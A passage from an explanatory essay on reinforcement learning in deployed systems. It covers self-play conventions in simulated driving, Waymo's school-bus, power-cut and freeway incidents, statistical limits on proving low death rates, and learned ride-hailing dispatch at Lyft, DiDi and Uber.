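If both cars go, they crash, and if both yield, they waste time. The other two outcomes are Nash equilibria, because neither car can gain by changing its own choice. The main road has priority in one, as human drivers expect, and the side road has priority in the other. The total reward is 3 in both, so the reward does not favour the human rule.

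Early accidents of training can decide between them. If a car expects the other to go with probability $p$, going is worth $-10p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 12p$ on average, and yielding is worth $p$. Going is better when $p$ is below 2/13, or about 15%. Suppose that, by chance, side-road cars go 20% of the time early in training and main-road cars go 10% of the time. The main-road cars then do better to yield and the side-road cars do better to go. As both adjust, the difference grows until the side road always has priority. (There is a third equilibrium, in which both cars go 15% of the time, but a small departure from it starts the same process.)

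More self-play cannot correct this, since the cars already do as well as they can with each other. But when one of these cars is on the side road and a human driver is on the main road, both go and they crash, and if their positions are swapped, both wait.

Two-player games such as Go and poker do not have this problem, because one side's gain is the other's loss. If such a game has several equilibria, a player can use the strategy from any of them and still be sure of the same average result against any opponent. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, note that most of the successes of self-play came in games of this kind, whereas drivers have partly shared interests. Their policy reached 99.8% of its destinations in 10,000 unfamiliar Waymo scenes, while 0.44% of vehicles collided and 0.31% left the road. Copies of the policy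 drove the other vehicles, so a mistaken convention they all shared would not have lowered the score. Each scene lasts at most nine seconds, and at the same rate a car driving continuously would collide or leave the road about every 20 minutes.

Real conventions can depend on much more than which road a car is on. The 59–41 split suggests that the Tartu cars used other cues, perhaps distance or speed, to settle who went first. Gigaflow's randomised drivers reduce the danger by teaching the agent to be careful. If other cars go 30% of the time for reasons the agent cannot observe, going is worth −1.6 in the game above and yielding is worth 0.3. This caution prevents many crashes, but the agent still does not learn when other people expect it to go.

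A designer could instead add right of way to the reward, though this is difficult. A driving examiner can see at a glance whether a car has given way at a line, but the Tartu team has not yet found a general algorithm for deciding this.

### Half an hour of human driving

Another remedy is to use a little human data to favour the human convention. Cornelisse and Vinitsky first tried this for driving in 2024, on 200 scenes. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues repeated the idea in 2026 with 20 billion steps of experience in 15 hours. Their paper, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, reports that the simulator used in 2024 was so slow that 140 million steps took five days.

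They first trained a small network, the anchor $\tau$, to imitate recorded drivers. They then trained a new policy $\pi$ by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. During this second stage, they added a penalty for departing from the anchor:

$$\lambda \; \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right]$$

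The average covers the observations $o$ that the policy encounters, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the anchor yields with 90% probability at a certain junction. Before multiplication by $\lambda$, the penalty is 0 if the policy does the same, 0.37 if it yields half the time and 1.76 if it yields only 10% of the time. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation. In the yielding game, the penalty would break the tie between two conventions that earn the same reward. So little data may be enough because the policy learns to avoid crashes through self-play and needs the anchor only to learn which of several workable habits people use.

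The table shows results for 10,000 unfamiliar scenes in which the policy drove one car and all other road users followed their recorded paths. The last column gives the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road. The imitation program, SMART, learned mainly by copying recorded driving.

| Method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Completed safely |
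|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Regularised self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Regularised self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Regularised self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Regularised self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

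Regularising self-play with thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The remaining collisions were also milder. Under self-play alone, 23.3% of collisions involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, which makes serious injury much more likely, compared with 2.0% for the regularised policy that the researchers examined for severity. Self-play alone completed a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, often by squeezing through gaps, while regularised policies took 6.4 seconds and kept a greater distance from other cars.

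The headline result leaves out an increase in road departures. With 30 minutes of data, the car left the road more than twice as often as with self-play alone, so the share of scenes it completed safely hardly changed. Exchanging fast collisions for road departures may well be worthwhile, but Cornelisse and colleagues did not report how severe the departures were.

Replayed drivers are also an imperfect substitute for people, because they keep to their recorded paths whatever the policy does. Policies trained directly against replays had even lower at-fault collision rates with them, 0.2% to 0.3%, but did worse than regularised policies when each drove among copies of itself. A low collision rate against replays may therefore partly reflect skill at driving among cars that never react. In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the regularised policies' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and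 2.8%.

*SPACeR* (2025) uses a much larger anchor, which it describes as a model of human driving that supplies a human-like reward signal during self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues report that this anchor learned from all 500,000 scenes in Waymo's training data, and that consulting it took so much computation that training stopped at 1 billion steps. They used 20 times as much self-play and about 200 recorded scenes, or 30 minutes of driving. Their smaller anchor takes less computation to consult, but the comparison does not establish which method drives better around people.

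### New cities and other kinds of traffic

Self-play is attractive for training cars to drive in a new city because it needs a map instead of months of recorded driving. *SHRED* (2026) describes a method called NOMAD that uses self-play to transfer policies between maps. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that policies trained without human demonstrations also worked in other cities and on other datasets.

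A map shows which side of the road to use but not how boldly local drivers merge. Gigaflow trained on mirrored maps as well as ordinary ones, which probably helped it in nuPlan's scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left. Learning unwritten habits would still require data from local drivers. An anchor trained on Waymo's American recordings could give a car in Tartu American driving habits, so half an hour of Estonian driving might be better for training the anchor than 30 hours from the United States.

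*SHRED* also points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists are smaller than its cars but use the same motion model, so a simulated pedestrian cannot turn on the spot or step sideways. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own motion model, goals and rewards.

It is less clear whether the other cars need to be copies of the policy. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with ordinary training, in which the policy drove one car among replayed and rule-based traffic. Across six sets of driving tests, the best self-play version scored about the same on average as ordinary training. But in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), a study of camera-based driving, self-play raised the score from 30.1 to 33.2 out of 100. Part of that gain could come from the extra training data each simulated scene yields when every car in it is learning.

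### From lists of objects to a physical car

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that their work took place entirely in simulation and supports no claim about physical cars. The tests of the Tartu policies and of regularised self-play also took place in simulation. The learned controllers in the CIRCLES experiment ran on real cars, but they controlled only the cars' speed on a motorway.

The closest test on a full-size car comes from *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which presents a way to run a policy trained in the CARLA simulator without further training on the road. A model that processes images and language guides the policy's training, and nothing indicates that the policy learned by self-play. According to *Sim2Real-AD*, such tests are scarce because policies often rely on an overhead view that only a simulator can supply, and because they learn how strongly to steer or brake from a simulated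 car, which responds differently from a real one.

The second mismatch appears even between simulators. The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers randomly varied the effect of steering and acceleration by up to 10% in training, a form of domain randomization. *TerraZero* cautions that such variation does not fully correct for differences in tyre friction, suspension and air resistance.

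The first mismatch is harder to fix. The Tartu policies receive the exact position and speed of the 63 nearest objects within 100 metres, even those behind a wall. Gigaflow adds some noise and limits how many road users an agent observes, but it also does not model objects blocking the view of others. A real car has to detect objects with cameras and other sensors, which miss some and register others that are not there.

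Perfect detection changes both what a policy learns and how well it performs. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. If the car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 9 metres from 30 km/h. A careful driver slows down before reaching the van in case someone is there. A policy trained with perfect detection does not learn to do this, because its input always shows whether someone is behind the van, and slowing down gains nothing when no one is. Adding sensor noise after training does not teach it to slow down.

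Rowe and colleagues went furthest towards replacing exact object lists with camera images. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws road users as plain boxes from the driver's viewpoint. Learning from these images by trial and error would take too long, so they first trained a teacher policy by self-play on the exact lists. A second policy, the student, then drove every car using only the images and learned to copy what the teacher would have done. Finally, they adapted the student's image processing to real photographs and left the part that plans the route through traffic unchanged.

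Rowe and colleagues tested the student in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes in photographic detail. The student scored 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. When it collided, its average speed was 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the imitator. In the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, the imitator scored higher, 32.5 to 21.6. They found that the imitator often outran the attackers, while the student gave way and got stuck. *TerraTransfer* (2026) similarly uses a self-play policy to teach a camera-based one.

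The world of boxes contains no debris, rain or low sun. The teacher also has information that the student lacks, and more training may not remove this difference. When the teacher brakes for a pedestrian behind a van, the student's images show only the van and look the same as they would if nobody were behind it.

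## Driverless taxis on public roads

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless taxis. The cars' sensors cannot see through a parked van, and the cars share the road with people who never trained alongside them. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a memo from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts the fleet's total at 100 million miles by July 2025, growing by about two million a week. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the taxis ran in 15 American cities by November 2026.

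### What part reinforcement learning plays

A company that records a lot of human driving can train a policy to copy it. Imitation teaches habits that self-play may never discover, but recordings contain few emergencies. If drivers have a near-collision once every 20,000 miles, 100,000 miles of recordings contain about five. A policy that copies people can also drift into positions for which the recordings contain no example.

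*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), a paper by Waymo researchers, combined imitation of more than 100,000 miles of city driving with reinforcement learning using simple rewards. Like the anchor in regularised self-play, the recordings keep the policy close to human habits in ordinary traffic, where they are plentiful. The reward has more influence in near-collisions, of which there are few recordings. Imitation alone already did well on easy test scenarios, but the combined policy failed over 38% less often on the most challenging ones.

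Later driving research often uses the same combination. *SimWAM* (2026), which presents a research system, describes reinforcement learning as a refinement that complements imitation.

These papers do not establish what software Waymo's taxis run. In its accounts of the two failures below, Waymo mentions software that predicts what other road users will do, features that control giving way, and remote staff who answer queries from the cars. It does not disclose which parts engineers wrote by hand, which were trained on recordings, and which, if any, were trained with rewards. The failures therefore show how a driving system built by any method can fail when its software or surroundings change, but they are not evidence against reinforcement learning in particular.

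### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm, the sign that swings out while children get on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report of a similar incident.

Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer files with NHTSA for a recall. Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path.

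Suppose the car's rule is to move whenever its predictor puts the chance that it is blocking a bus above 50%. If the old predictor gave 20% beside a stopped school bus and the new one gives 60%, the same rule now sends the car past the bus. Engineers who tested the rule with the old predictor would have found nothing wrong with it.

The cars had detected these buses, since they had stopped or were stopping for them. Waymo had changed its software, while the road had stayed the same, and the change exposed two rules ranked in the wrong order. Staying put for a loading school bus should always take priority over clearing its path. Waymo corrected the order in an update that reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the defect because they ran the same software, whereas a human driver who misunderstands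 the law is a danger at only a few bus stops.

Waymo linked 12 police citations to this defect and reported no collisions. School officials had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Not every violation leads to a citation, but some of these may have had causes other than the defect.

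*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that violations continued after the recall and that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January 2026. At least one later violation seems to have had another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus too.

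This time the software had not determined whether the signals were active, and the person responsible for resolving the question wrongly told the car that no stop was required. Putting the two rules in the right order would therefore probably not have helped. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, although schools were closed for part of that time. The company says its cars meet thousands of school buses every week. At 2,000 encounters a week, a mistake made once in 2,000 encounters would happen about once a week, but a test track would be unlikely to reveal it.

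### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the reply before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

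At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to arrive much faster than usual, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some were caused by traffic jams rather than dark signals.

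A remote-assistance centre with enough staff for normal days can be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of needing help at any moment, independently of the others. On average 8 cars need help, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so 20 assistants are almost always enough. If a power cut raises the chance to 10% for every car, about 80 need help at once and about 60 have to wait. Adding cars on normal days would not reveal the problem, because their requests would still be spread out in time.

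Waymo's rule for dark traffic signals was sound, but its rule that cars wait for confirmation failed. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. This outage affected hundreds of cars at once, and because they lacked information about how far it extended, they could ask for help at one junction after another. Waiting is a safeguard when one car is in doubt, but hundreds of stopped taxis can block a street, which a trading halt does not do.

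Crash statistics leave out much of the harm this causes. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. In seven incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. because suspending rides does not clear stationary cars from the road.

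The city also had evidence that, during an earlier emergency in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the December disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. His view fits the evidence on staffing, although software also decided when the cars should ask for help.

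Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out so that the cars send fewer requests. Both measures depend on the cars and staff staying in contact. Matt Wansley and a co-author have called for emergency plans that also cover a loss of communications, when no car could receive remote help. The co-author mentions this proposal in a commentary on the website of Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School.

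San Francisco asked the state to make emergency plans compulsory, with requirements that increase with fleet size, and to give cities data on stopped cars. Waymo argued that the outage raised no issue for the commission's current rulemaking. On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved broader rules that let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations (Zhou, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, 2026). Local officials can also close areas to driverless cars electronically during emergencies (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026), though a closure does not by itself remove cars already stuck there.

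### Floods, roadworks and hand signals

More recalls followed in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers freeway construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports two more that Waymo filed in November.

| Recall | What happened | Reported cause or circumstances |
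|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | On faster roads, cars slowed for lanes that might be too flooded to cross, but did not always stop | The cars had detected the possible flooding |
| June 2026 | Cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones | They put avoiding other hazards first, failed to recognise the zone, or both |
| November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | "Unusual circumstances"; Waymo is still working on a remedy |
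| November 2026 | A car that was following a police officer's directions had a collision | Something temporarily hid the officer from the car |

In the flooded lanes, the cars detected the hazard but responded too weakly, so better detection would not have been enough. The hidden officer is closer to a problem of partial observability. An instruction can still apply when the person who gave it is out of sight, so a car has to remember it, much as it has to remember a pedestrian who walks behind a van.

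Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones again after the June recall. On 5 November, three of them entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard" to public safety and similar incidents on 18 May, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it suspended freeway driving in other states too. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work, but the cars still operate on California's ordinary streets.

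### The crash record against human drivers

Waymo nevertheless says its cars have 80% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers and 91% fewer that cause serious injury, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's figure of 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, a reduction of 92%.

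These percentages depend on the human benchmark as well as on the fleet. If a fleet has 0.8 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers have 4, the reduction is 80%. If human drivers on the same streets at the same hours have only 2, it is 60%. Human benchmarks usually start from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, while a taxi company can log every contact, so a comparison that ignores this difference makes the taxis look worse than they are relative to human drivers. National averages make them look better than they are if they include dangerous rural roads where the taxis do not run.

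A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), offers some support from outside the company. It found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, but that is compatible with a falling rate. If the cars drive four times as far and have three times as many crashes, the rate falls by a quarter. However, a falling rate does not show how much the cars outperform people.

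Deciding which human driver to compare the car with in a single crash is also hard. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that in its peer-reviewed model a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

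This is good evidence of quick braking, but it does not show whether the car should have been going 17 mph. The same braking force over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount. Here the reduction is at least $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, so a car that approached at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. A careful driver might well have already slowed down on seeing the SUV, the other children and a crossing guard. NHTSA's investigation covers the car's intended behaviour near schools, including its speed, and what it did after the impact.

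### How many miles would prove a low death rate

Injury crashes are common enough to measure fairly quickly, but deaths are much rarer. If a fleet has one injury crash per million miles, it will have about 100 in 100 million miles, and chance alone gives that count a standard error of about 10%.

Suppose fatal events happen independently at a constant rate $r$ per mile. The probability of none in $n$ miles is

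$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-rn}$$

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record without deaths would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives

$$r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a driverless fleet covers 100 million miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate is 3 per 100 million miles. The average on American roads is about 1.1, so the fleet could still be nearly three times as deadly as human drivers. Bringing the bound down to 1.1 would take about 270 million miles without a death, or more than two and a half years at two million miles a week.

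A fleet that is safer than human drivers will often fail the test of driving 270 million miles without a death. If its death rate is half the human one, it can expect 1.5 deaths over that distance and has only a 22% chance of having none. One death raises the required distance to about 430 million miles. Analysts also have to decide whether to count a death when another driver hits a stationary taxi.

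The rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles covers all kinds of road, so it may be the wrong target for taxis that mostly drive on city streets. Showing that they meet a lower target would take more miles, for example 600 million for a target of 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles.

### After an update or in a new city

The calculation also assumes that the death rate stays constant, as if the same driver had driven every mile under the same conditions. But Waymo's software changes regularly. The release with the school-bus defect was in wide use for about eight weeks, in which the fleet would have driven roughly 16 million miles at its 2025 pace. Even with no deaths, those miles alone would give an upper bound of 19 deaths per 100 million miles, about 17 times the human average.

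Throwing away all earlier miles after each update would be excessive, because most of the software and most of the traffic stay the same. Counting them in full assumes that the update made nothing worse. A compromise is to give each old mile a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n_{\text{new}} + w\,n_{\text{old}}}$$

With 16 million new miles and 100 million old ones, all without a death, the upper bound on the death rate is 2.6 per 100 million miles if the old miles get a weight of 1, and 4.5 if they get a weight of one half. The right weight depends on how much the change matters, which can't be measured from the death record until the taxis have driven many more miles. The same difficulty arose in choosing how quickly the navigation program should forget its old trips.

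Developers can learn more quickly by studying events that happen often, such as hard braking or failures to give way, and by running old and new software through the same recorded or simulated situations. Releasing an update to a few cars first also limits the damage from any mistake. But these checks have to include the situation in which a defect appears. Comparing crash rates would not have revealed the school-bus defect, which caused no collisions. Waymo's engineers found it by investigating an increase in cars passing stopped buses.

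Driving experience from one city is useful in another only to the extent that the roads, weather and drivers are similar. When Waymo enters a new city, its preparation includes trials on closed courses and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto. This lets engineers find common differences before the cars carry many passengers, but a few months of testing may not include a flood or power cut. Even within one city, experience on ordinary streets did not prepare the cars for every closed freeway lane.

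The car can also change. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger-safety plan in August 2026 for a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. Miles driven in the older Jaguars are weak evidence of how differently placed sensors or brakes will perform, so some of the safety evidence has to be collected again for the new vehicle.

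## Ride-hailing dispatch that keeps learning

A ride-hailing company gets feedback much faster than a driverless-taxi company trying to measure its death rate. Lyft, which operates mainly in the United States, matches riders with drivers hundreds of millions of times a year and soon finds out whether each match led to a completed trip. In 2021 it introduced a matching program that keeps learning from these outcomes while it runs. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at Lyft, call it the first documented ride-hailing system to do so.

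### What a driver's position is worth

Every few seconds, Lyft's program collects all waiting riders and available drivers and solves a single assignment problem. Each possible pair has a weight, and a standard optimisation method finds the set of pairs with the highest total weight, allowing one driver per rider. Azagirre and colleagues give an example with two riders and two drivers, with these pickup times in minutes:

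| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Rider 1, who requests a ride at 6:00 | 3 | 2 |
| Rider 2, who requests a ride at 6:01 | 10 | 5 |

A program that immediately dispatches the nearest driver sends driver B to Rider 1, leaving driver A for Rider 2. The drivers spend a total of 12 minutes reaching their passengers. Swapping the drivers would reduce the total to 8 minutes, but the program can only find that assignment by waiting for Rider 2's request.

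This saving requires no learning. Learning helps with what happens after the trip, when the driver needs another passenger. Lyft estimates a value $V(s)$, which is how much an average driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate is $225. Leaving out cancellations, the weight of a match is

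$$w = r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the fare, $d$ is the trip's duration, $s$ is the driver's current state and $s'$ is the state at the destination.

Suppose a rider wants a $20 trip to a district where a driver's value is $50. Driver A is three minutes away in the busy centre, where the value is $60. Driver B is four minutes away in a quiet suburb, where it is $45. Ignoring the discount, the match is worth 20 + 50 − 60 = $10 with A and 20 + 50 − 45 = $25 with B. The program sends B, although A is nearer, and keeps A free for the next rider in the centre.

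The values matter mainly when drivers or riders are scarce and the program has to decide who waits. When every rider and driver gets a match, the total includes the same destinations and starting points however the program pairs them.

After each round of matching, the program updates the value of each driver's starting state:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\bigr]$$

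The learning rate $\alpha$ is a fixed fraction, as in the navigation example. If the old value is 40, the fare is 15, the discounted destination value is 35 and $\alpha$ is 10%, the new value is 41. A driver who stays idle earns nothing in that round, which slightly lowers the value. In Miami, the values rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and were similar to them again a few days later.

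Few drivers pass any one street corner in a given hour, so Lyft builds each value from shared components such as map squares, time bands and vehicle types. Azagirre and colleagues decided against a deep neural network because they considered it too opaque for such a critical system.

DiDi, a Chinese company, uses a similar method in some of its international markets. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that assigns drivers every two seconds and updates its values every ten. The values depend only on location, so the program has to relearn them as demand moves around the city during the day. DiDi could not get reliable feedback on individual trips quickly enough, so the program updates its values before each trip, learning partly from a separate model's estimate of the probability that the trip will be completed.

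In both companies' systems, reinforcement learning only supplies the values and a conventional optimiser makes the assignments, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says of DiDi.

### Switching a policy on and off

A company normally tests a new program on a random half of its customers. This fails for dispatch because both halves share the same drivers. If the new policy spreads drivers better across a city, riders in the other half also get faster pickups, so the comparison understates the benefit.

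Lyft instead used a switchback experiment, which alternates two policies over time for everyone in a region. It randomized the order of the policies within each pair of periods and reversed that order in the second week, so that both policies ran at the same hours of the same weekdays. With the learned values, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the additional revenue at more than $30 million a year. Azagirre and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

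One weakness of switchbacks is carryover, in which one policy still affects results after the company has switched to the other. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) explains why this works against a policy that plans ahead. When the company switches to such a policy, drivers are still where the short-sighted one left them. When it switches back, the short-sighted policy benefits from drivers the other policy placed well.

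Suppose a city would have 100 completed rides an hour if the old policy ran permanently and 110 if the new one did. After each switch, the rate closes 63% of the remaining gap every hour, or 95% in three hours. Lyft's measurements took a similar time, two to three hours, to settle. If the policies strictly alternate in periods of $L$ hours, the measured improvement in rides per hour is

$$10\left(1 - \frac{2}{L}\tanh\frac{L}{2}\right)$$

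| Length of each period | Data discarded after each switch | Measured improvement (true value 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | None | 0.8 |
| 3 hours | None | 4.0 |
| 6 hours | None | 6.7 |
| 6 hours | First 3 hours | 9.7 |

If the new policy also had an immediate drawback, such as sending drivers from further away, short periods could make a good policy look harmful.

Discarding data after a switch is called burn-in. Lyft discarded data on both sides of each switch and concluded that it needed periods of more than four hours. Such long periods make experiments slow. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) points out that precision depends on the number of assignments, and a week has 168 one-hour periods but only 28 six-hour periods.

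Hu and Wager show that with carryover, the error of a standard switchback of length $T$ can't shrink faster than $T^{-1/3}$. At that rate, halving the error takes an experiment eight times as long, compared with four times without carryover. A suitable burn-in brings the rate back close to $T^{-1/2}$. In simulations in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025), an estimate that ignored a carryover effect of 0.2 was too low by about 0.2. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns that switchbacks may be unsuitable when carryover is large or the system changes rapidly.

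DiDi tested its program for two weeks in five cities, switching policies every three hours. Driver income rose by 1.3% on average, with gains of 2.0% and 1.3% in the two largest cities. In the two smallest, it fell by 0.7% and rose by 0.1%, and the share of requests that ended in a completed trip fell in both. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that the simple policy is hard to beat where drivers and riders are sparse. Carryover between periods may also have contributed, since three-hour periods would show all of the new policy's immediate drawbacks but only part of its later benefits.

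When DiDi adopted the program permanently in one large city, performance was about 5.3% higher than a prediction based partly on 36 nearby cities. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues say that tests that alternate between policies usually underestimate long-term effects. But the 5.3% is for an undisclosed mixture of measures, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.3% rise in income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* puts the reliably measured gains at about one percent, which is still valuable at DiDi's scale.

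### Is continued learning responsible for the gains?

Behdin and colleagues use Lyft as a leading example in their argument that deployed agents should keep learning. Dispatch suits the argument well because the agent's actions constantly change its environment and completed trips provide a steady supply of rewards.

In the comparison periods of Lyft's experiment, the matching program ran without any learned values, so the results combine the benefit of considering a driver's next trip with the benefit of updating the values live. Values learned the month before and then frozen might have produced much of the improvement.

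Uber, Lyft's larger competitor, retrains its values weekly instead. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* says that live learning is difficult because the program's decisions affect people and its stability comes first. Uber has deployed the method in more than 400 cities. In switchback experiments, it raised driver earnings by 0.52% and reduced rider cancellations by 2.2%. These figures don't show whether weekly retraining works better than Lyft's method, because the two companies started from different matching programs.

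DiDi's simulations come closer to a direct comparison. The table shows the increase in driver income compared with a policy that only minimises pickup distance, averaged over three simulated days in each city.

| City | Frozen neural network | Earlier live-learning program | Final live-learning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2.9% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| II | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| III | 3.1% | 2.9% | 4.2% |

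Live learning did better in most cases. The programs differed in other ways, and three days is a short time for a frozen network to become outdated.

Behdin and colleagues tested the effect of ageing with a simulated pendulum that an agent has to swing upright. They gradually increased the friction in its joint, as rust would, saved copies of the learning agent's policy every 30,000 steps, and then ran the copies without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. On the rusting one, the copies got worse because they applied too little force, while the learning agent stayed close to its best. This demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but the agent received an accurate reward at every step, and failed swings harmed nobody.

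Their other commercial example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and is retrained and redeployed every 1.5 to 2 hours. Its makers reported a 28% higher acceptance rate with 21% fewer suggestions. The interval between updates is thus seconds at Lyft, hours at Cursor and a week at Uber. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning if the agent decides when to retrain. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often a policy should change and whether a person should approve each change.

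### When a policy updates itself

The main argument for approval is that nobody can test a policy whose values change every few seconds. An experiment also covers only the conditions in which it ran. Hu and Wager note that a switchback experiment in December 2025 would measure the policy's effect during that month's holidays and weather, which may differ from its effect in July.

Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy's test results also become outdated as the world changes. This is true, but engineers can rerun old tests on a frozen policy and get the same behaviour. An update can introduce a new mistake, as Waymo's software release did with school buses, and engineers have less chance to catch it beforehand when a policy updates itself.

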